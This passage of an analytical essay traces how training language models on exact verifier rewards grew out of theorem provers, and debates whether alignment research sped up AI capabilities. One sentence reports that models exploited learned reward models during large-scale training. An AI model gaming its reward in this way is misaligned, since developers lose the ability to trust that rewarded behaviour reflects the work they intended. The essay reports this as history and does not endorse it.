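| | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2024 | August 2024 | January 2025 |
| Tasks | Mathematics in ordinary language | Proofs in Lean | Mathematics, programming and logic |
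| Source of reward | Learned reward model | Lean | Answer keys, software tests and format rules |
| Attempts per problem | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| Longest attempt, in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Penalty for moving away from the reference model (β) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

R1-Zero had far more room to reason and was much freer to depart from its earlier behaviour. During training, its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work. Nobody had trained it on examples of this. The program rewarded correct answers and the required format, but didn't score the reasoning.

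Of these three projects, the prover was the first to give GRPO exact verdicts directly. Guo and colleagues say they trained R1 without a learned judge because they had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models would have taken more computation and complicated the process. It is plausible that they also learned from Lean to do this, but their description of R1's training mentions no theorem prover, and they cite the DeepSeekMath paper when they explain GRPO.

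The staff lists support both routes. Six of R1's 18 core contributors had also worked on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and at least eight had worked on DeepSeekMath. The R1 paper credits Junxiao Song, one of those who worked on all three, with proposing GRPO, writing its first version and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, but gives no date for the rewards. Song could have brought the idea of such rewards from Lean to R1, or could have used them in ordinary mathematics first.

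R1 also lacks much of what distinguished the provers, including a search program like HyperTree Proof Search and a proof assistant that reports the remaining goals. The model writes one long chain of reasoning, and no separate program controls when it backtracks. Guo and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model needs "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" to develop its abilities. AlphaProof's developers could have written much the same, with Lean as the verifier, but the two groups could easily have reached that view independently.

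After R1, reasoning models probably influenced theorem proving rather than the reverse. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, released three months later, both reasoned at length in ordinary language before writing a proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt, the same as R1-Zero's for most of its training.

### Where the name came from

The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from a project with no proof checker in it. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used it in November 2024 for one stage in training a family of open language models. They explain the method as a change to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually trains a model to increase the average of

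r(x, y) − β · KL

where r(x, y) is a learned model's score for the answer y to the prompt x, and β · KL is the penalty that GRPO also uses. Their version increases the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL

where v(x, y) is 10 if a program confirms that the answer is correct and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a learned judge gives a fluent wrong answer 7 and a clumsy correct one 4. The usual method favours the wrong answer. With verifiable rewards, the scores are 0 and 10.

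Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. The algorithm was PPO, not GRPO. Adding a learned model's score to the verified reward gave worse results than using the verified reward alone. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, this stage raised the MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3% in 75 training steps.

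Lambert and colleagues call the method new, but they also describe it as a simplified form of methods such as STaR, or a simpler form of reinforcement learning on the results of running code. They note that others had already used it for mathematics alone. Their explanation of the method doesn't mention theorem proving, although Xin and colleagues had trained a prover on exact verdicts three months earlier. The documented chain of citations runs from the Hex paper to STaR to Tülu 3. GPT-f and OpenAI's second prover belong to a side branch, which STaR cites.

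### What the dates allow

| Date | Theorem proving | Reasoning in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | HOList trains a network on its own proofs | – |
| September 2020 | GPT-f does this with a pretrained language model | – |
| October 2021 | – | Cobbe and colleagues train verifiers to rank solutions |
| February 2022 | OpenAI's second prover trains for eight rounds in Lean | – |
| March 2022 | – | STaR trains on reasoning that reaches the right answer |
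| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search trains while it searches | – |
| February 2024 | – | DeepSeekMath introduces GRPO |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof solves three olympiad problems | – |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 uses GRPO with Lean | – |
| September 2024 | – | OpenAI announces o1 |
| November 2024 | – | Tülu 3 names reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| January 2025 | – | DeepSeek releases R1 |

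Work on theorem provers came first, so it could have influenced everything in the right-hand column. But HyperTree Proof Search came out too late to influence STaR. AlphaProof's olympiad result came only two months before o1, so the announcement can hardly have prompted OpenAI to train a reasoning model, although people at the two companies may have known of each other's work earlier.

### The people behind o1

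OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering, but it has not published the algorithm or explained what determined the rewards. The best public evidence about which earlier work led to o1 is therefore its list of contributors.

Polu and Sutskever thank Szymon Sidor and Jakub Pachocki for guiding the GPT-f project and inspiring many of its ideas. OpenAI's credits for o1 list Sidor and Pachocki among the research leaders and Sutskever among the foundational contributors. So people who helped train a language model on a proof checker's verdicts in 2020 also had important roles in o1.

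The same credits show at least as strong a link to the work on learned verifiers. Mark Chen, Łukasz Kaiser and Jerry Tworek, who co-wrote the GSM8K paper, were also leaders of the o1 research, and their co-authors Cobbe and Kosaraju were foundational contributors. Sidor and Pachocki also had experience with reinforcement learning from OpenAI Five, a system that used it to learn the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019. Polu, the first author of both OpenAI prover papers, left the company in 2022.

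Some people worked on both GPT-f and o1, and it is plausible that they used what they had learned from the prover when they worked on o1. The claim that o1's training method came from GPT-f is unsupported. Schulman's influence on reasoning models is easier to trace through PPO than through GPT-f.

### Researchers who changed companies

Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the creators of HyperTree Proof Search, left Meta and founded the French company Mistral with Arthur Mensch in 2023. Mistral released its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025, five months after R1, and trained it with a modified form of GRPO. The founders' experience with Lean may have helped them see the value of exact rewards sooner. But GRPO came from DeepSeek, and Magistral appeared too late to be a source of the method. Mistral later returned to formal proofs with Leanstral.

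Christian Szegedy, who had worked on DeepMath and HOList, and Yuhuai Wu helped found Elon Musk's company xAI, also in 2023. Both had long experience of theorem proving, and xAI went on to build reasoning models. The claim that they brought a particular training method with them remains unsupported.

Julian Schrittwieser worked on AlphaProof at Google DeepMind and later moved to Anthropic. The public record doesn't show which part of his experience, if any, went into Anthropic's models. His move is sometimes taken as a sign that AlphaProof's methods spread to other companies, but he had earlier helped create AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, which learned board games by reinforcement learning. He would therefore have known how to train a system on exact verdicts without ever having used Lean.

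### Board games and code

The rules of a board game determine who has won, and Polu and Sutskever compared learning to prove theorems with learning to play Go, which they called "a miniature formal system". Before R1 appeared, researchers had also rewarded models for writing code that passed its tests, and Lambert and colleagues cite such work as related to their method.

The link with code is visible in R1, whose developers ran its code for competition programming problems against prepared test cases and based the reward on the results. Such tests are weaker than a proof, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs. But they work on ordinary software and don't require translating the problem into Lean.

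## Would verifier-driven training have come without alignment research?

Training with exact verifiers, such as Lean, answer keys and software tests, would probably have come without alignment research, though perhaps later. This is much less clear for learned judges of ordinary prose. Alignment research, which includes work on scalable oversight, aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some critics argue that this research, especially learning from human feedback and training verifiers, has also made AI more capable and so hastened the dangers that worried the researchers. This criticism applies less to verifiers if others would have developed verifier-driven training anyway.

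### The charge against oversight research

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such a side effect a capabilities externality. A new version of a model may score higher on a safety measure because it is better at everything. They count a higher score as clear progress only if the model is otherwise no more capable, since a smarter model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

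One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is learning from user preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them tends to make it smarter, though researchers often describe this as teaching it human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and favour methods that improve only safety.

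They count reasoning as a general capability, so a verifier that helps a model solve more mathematics problems has an externality almost by definition. OpenAI's work on process supervision is a good example. Under process supervision, a verifier learns from human judgments of each step instead of from whether the final answer was right. Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, describes how people labeled about a million steps in 100,000 solutions written by GPT-4. The trained verifier then chose among many new solutions to each test problem:

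| Way of choosing a solution | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Verifier trained on individual steps | 78% |

Lightman suggests this could be a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a model behave as people want. Here, rewarding reasoning that people could follow and approve of also gave better results, so developers would have a commercial reason to do it. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, the same improvement is an externality. The two descriptions rest on the same facts but differ on whether faster progress is harmful.

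Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues more broadly that alignment techniques make models more acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which makes them better products and speeds up the development of superintelligent AI. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. Nielsen had already discussed the problem in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, but thinks the greater danger is the destructive power that advanced AI would provide, whether or not people control it.

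If alignment research were responsible for verifier-driven training, that would be a more serious criticism of it than the criticism that it made ChatGPT polite. Politeness makes a model easier to sell, but training with a verifier can make it better at mathematics and programming.

### Christiano's defence and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argues that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study its failures. More ambitious proposals, such as training AI systems to debate each other, also rely on learning a reward from an expensive judge.

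Christiano also thinks the work on RLHF accelerated AI very little, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well at the time and companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. His rough guess is that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He doesn't claim that every RLHF project helps alignment, and says researchers should show which important failures their work addresses.

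Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum that published the essay, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's free chat interface and its stronger underlying model.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than about its effect. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Neither had a way to measure how far the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and Habryka guessed 8 to 16.

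Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who would have done the work otherwise. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done something equally good without the earlier RLHF research. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that teams with no ties to Christiano's would be better evidence. The history of theorem proving offers some evidence of that kind for verifiers.

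### The argument from theorem proving

The argument has three premises:

1. The people who trained provers on checkers' verdicts had reasons other than supervising AI.
2. By 2022, they were filtering proofs with a checker, searching over proof steps, using a learned value function and training models on checked output.
3. If people developed a method for other reasons, it doesn't depend on alignment research.

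If all three are true, verifier-driven training could have come without alignment research.

The evidence for premise 1 is good, since none of the main papers' introductions mentions supervising AI as a reason for the work. Papers don't always include private motives, and OpenAI, which built GPT-f, has presented safety as part of its mission since it was founded. But Urban started MaLARea in 2007, long before OpenAI existed, Google built HOList, and Meta built HyperTree Proof Search.

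Premise 2 is also true, and HyperTree Proof Search combined all four parts in one system. But unlike later reasoning models, neither it nor GPT-f trained its policy on failed attempts or reasoned at length in ordinary language.

Premise 3 is the weakest, because people with other motives can still use tools that alignment researchers built. The earliest systems can't have done so, because Christiano began working on RLHF full-time in 2017, ten years after MaLARea and a year after DeepMath. GPT-f came later, but it learned by predicting the next piece of text in proofs that had passed the checker, which doesn't require a reward model or any other part of RLHF.

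The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of verifier. RLHF is verifier-driven training if a learned model of human preferences counts as a verifier, and Christiano and his colleagues developed it for alignment. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, a year before GPT-f. The provers therefore show at most that training on exact verdicts didn't need alignment research.

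### An independent origin doesn't show what happened

Even if every prover had been built without help from alignment research, the developers of reasoning models could have learned the method from work on human feedback. In that case, alignment research would still have caused the progress that critics complain about.

This is a good objection to a claim about the actual history, because the documented links between provers and reasoning models are thin. It is weaker against the counterfactual claim, which requires only that people would probably have taken another route. Provers were one such route and board games were another. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalls joining OpenAI with the question of how to let language models think for longer, as game programs did. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move,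 and without that time it was noticeably worse than the best human players.

Brown also uses Sudoku to show why verification helps. A puzzle is hard to solve, but a correct solution is easy to recognize, so a program with enough time can keep trying until it finds one. This idea is familiar from ordinary puzzles, and researchers in games, theorem proving and programming all had reasons to use it. Some of their work drew on expert iteration, which came from board games rather than alignment research.

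### A proof checker is not a judge of prose

Much oversight research deals with essays, advice and informal arguments, which no program can check exactly. Its researchers had to train models as judges and stop other models from exploiting the judges' mistakes. Work on theorem provers contributed little to this, so its history can't show that learned judges would have appeared without alignment research.

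That is largely right, so the conclusion has to be narrower. It still covers R1's reasoning, which DeepSeek trained without a learned judge. The provers' example had less influence on DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained with one.

Even the models trained to judge mathematical reasoning had mixed origins. In the talk, Lightman says that OpenAI's mathematics team aimed to make language models better at reasoning, and discusses alignment near the end, as an implication of the results. But the project also grew out of RLHF, whose success with other tasks led the team to ask whether human feedback on individual steps could draw out mathematical knowledge already in the model.

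Like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, the process verifier only ranked finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues left open how to use the same labels to train the model that writes the solutions. By 2023, OpenAI's published work on learned verifiers for mathematics had shown that a verifier could pick out better solutions, but not that a model could learn to write them from the verifier's scores. GPT-f, by contrast, had been learning from its own checked proofs since 2020.

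### Human feedback made reinforcement learning practical

The most serious objection is that reinforcement learning on a large language model is expensive and can easily go wrong, and much of the early practical experience with it came from work on human feedback. Christiano recalls that Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked on provers, started a larger team for this work at OpenAI in 2018. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time.

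Later methods for training on exact rewards reused the RLHF setup. GRPO adapts PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. On this view, theorem-proving researchers could get exact verdicts from proof checkers, but alignment researchers had worked out how to train a language model on rewards of any kind.

This history is mostly correct, and it is the best reason to think that alignment research brought reasoning models forward. But some of the setup came from outside alignment research. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO as a general algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers had also used reinforcement learning to train neural translation systems since about 2015, with an automatic score of translation quality as the reward. Without alignment research, someone who wanted to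 reward a language model for correct answers could still have built on this work.

The inherited penalty for moving away from the reference model also mattered less in R1-Zero, where it was much weaker than in DeepSeekMath. R1-Zero started from a model that had not been through RLHF. These facts make it harder to argue that the method would have been impossible without published work on human feedback, but they don't show that DeepSeek could have built R1 as early without that work.

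Expert iteration, which improved both GPT-f and STaR, also avoids the objection because it doesn't need PPO or GRPO. No one knows whether expert iteration alone could have produced a model as strong as R1.

### The same people did both

The two fields also shared people, especially at OpenAI. Lightman's co-authors included Sutskever, from the GPT-f project, and Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's alignment team. OpenAI's credits for o1 list Lightman and Daniel Selsam, who had earlier worked on Lean. It may therefore make little sense to ask what theorem proving would have achieved without alignment research, because OpenAI might not have had some of the people who built its provers, or they might have had less to work with.

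This weakens GPT-f as independent evidence. It matters less for MaLARea, rlCoP and HOList, which other groups had built by 2019. HyperTree Proof Search came from Meta but trained on problems that OpenAI had formalized, so it isn't fully independent. Without OpenAI, researchers would still have had neural provers that learned from their own proofs, but provers built on large pretrained language models might have come later.

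The overlap in researchers doesn't show which field influenced the other. Irving worked on provers before he worked on human feedback, so his experience with the exact verdicts of proof checkers could have influenced alignment research as easily as the reverse.

### Perhaps only the date changed

A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because it made AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something earlier or differently matters even if it would have happened eventually.

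The same reply counts against any simple defence of alignment research based on theorem proving. Critics such as Nielsen worry that AI is advancing faster than governments and other institutions can adapt. If alignment research brought verifier-driven training forward by two years, their worry would still apply, even if someone else would eventually have developed it.

The dates suggest a smaller effect, at least on the method. OpenAI announced o1 four years after it published GPT-f, so the idea of training a language model on exact verdicts was public for most of that time. Something else must have held reasoning models back, and a likely cause is that the underlying models were too weak. Christiano says most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3, and some methods he had hoped to use needed models roughly 100 times larger than he had expected. If reasoning models also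 had to wait for stronger base models, an earlier start on the training method would have saved little time.

Alignment research could still indirectly have made verifier-driven training arrive sooner. If Habryka is right that RLHF made ChatGPT successful and that ChatGPT attracted billions of dollars, some of that money paid for the stronger models that verifier-driven training needed. This version of the charge is about investment, not who invented the method, so the provers' history doesn't rebut it.

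### What evidence would change the answer

OpenAI's internal records would be the most useful evidence. If the first experiments behind o1 reused code and staff from RLHF, and earlier attempts without them had failed, alignment research would look much more important. If those first experiments began as expert iteration on problems with known answers, the argument from theorem proving would be stronger. It would also help to know whether Junxiao Song introduced exact rewards for ordinary mathematics at DeepSeek before or after the company's work with Lean.

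The researchers could also say more about where they got their ideas. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Lightman recalls that an early model trained with the new method beat all the special-purpose systems the team had built for mathematics. It also went back over its mistakes without prompting, which he had doubted a language model would ever do. His account suggests that reinforcement learning succeeded where years of more specialized work had not, though he doesn't say what determined the rewards.

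Such testimony has limits because few people want to conclude that their own work did harm. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* warns that the effects of research on alignment and capabilities are so hard to estimate that motivated reasoning can lead people to whatever answer they prefer. Critics can also be prone to motivated reasoning. A recollection is more convincing if it goes against the speaker's interests or if dated documents support it.

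One could also compare laboratories with and without alignment teams. If those without such teams adopted verifier-driven training just as early, after allowing for differences in money and computing power, that would weaken the case that it depended on alignment research. DeepSeek may have done little alignment work of its own, since Nielsen notes that its model appears to have few or no safeguards against helping with biological weapons. But it could read what OpenAI had published about RLHF, so its success doesn't show what it would have done without that research.

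Any such comparison also requires deciding what counts as alignment research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, complain that AI safety "remains poorly defined and inconsistently measured". Process supervision could count as alignment or capabilities research, since OpenAI's mathematics team wanted better reasoning and also hoped to make models easier to align.

Researchers could test the engineering objection more directly by training a base model like the one behind R1-Zero on the same problems with expert iteration alone, without PPO, GRPO or any other part of the RLHF setup. If the model came close to R1-Zero with similar computation, the RLHF tools would be convenient rather than necessary. If it fell far behind, critics would have better grounds for saying that alignment research supplied an essential part of the method.
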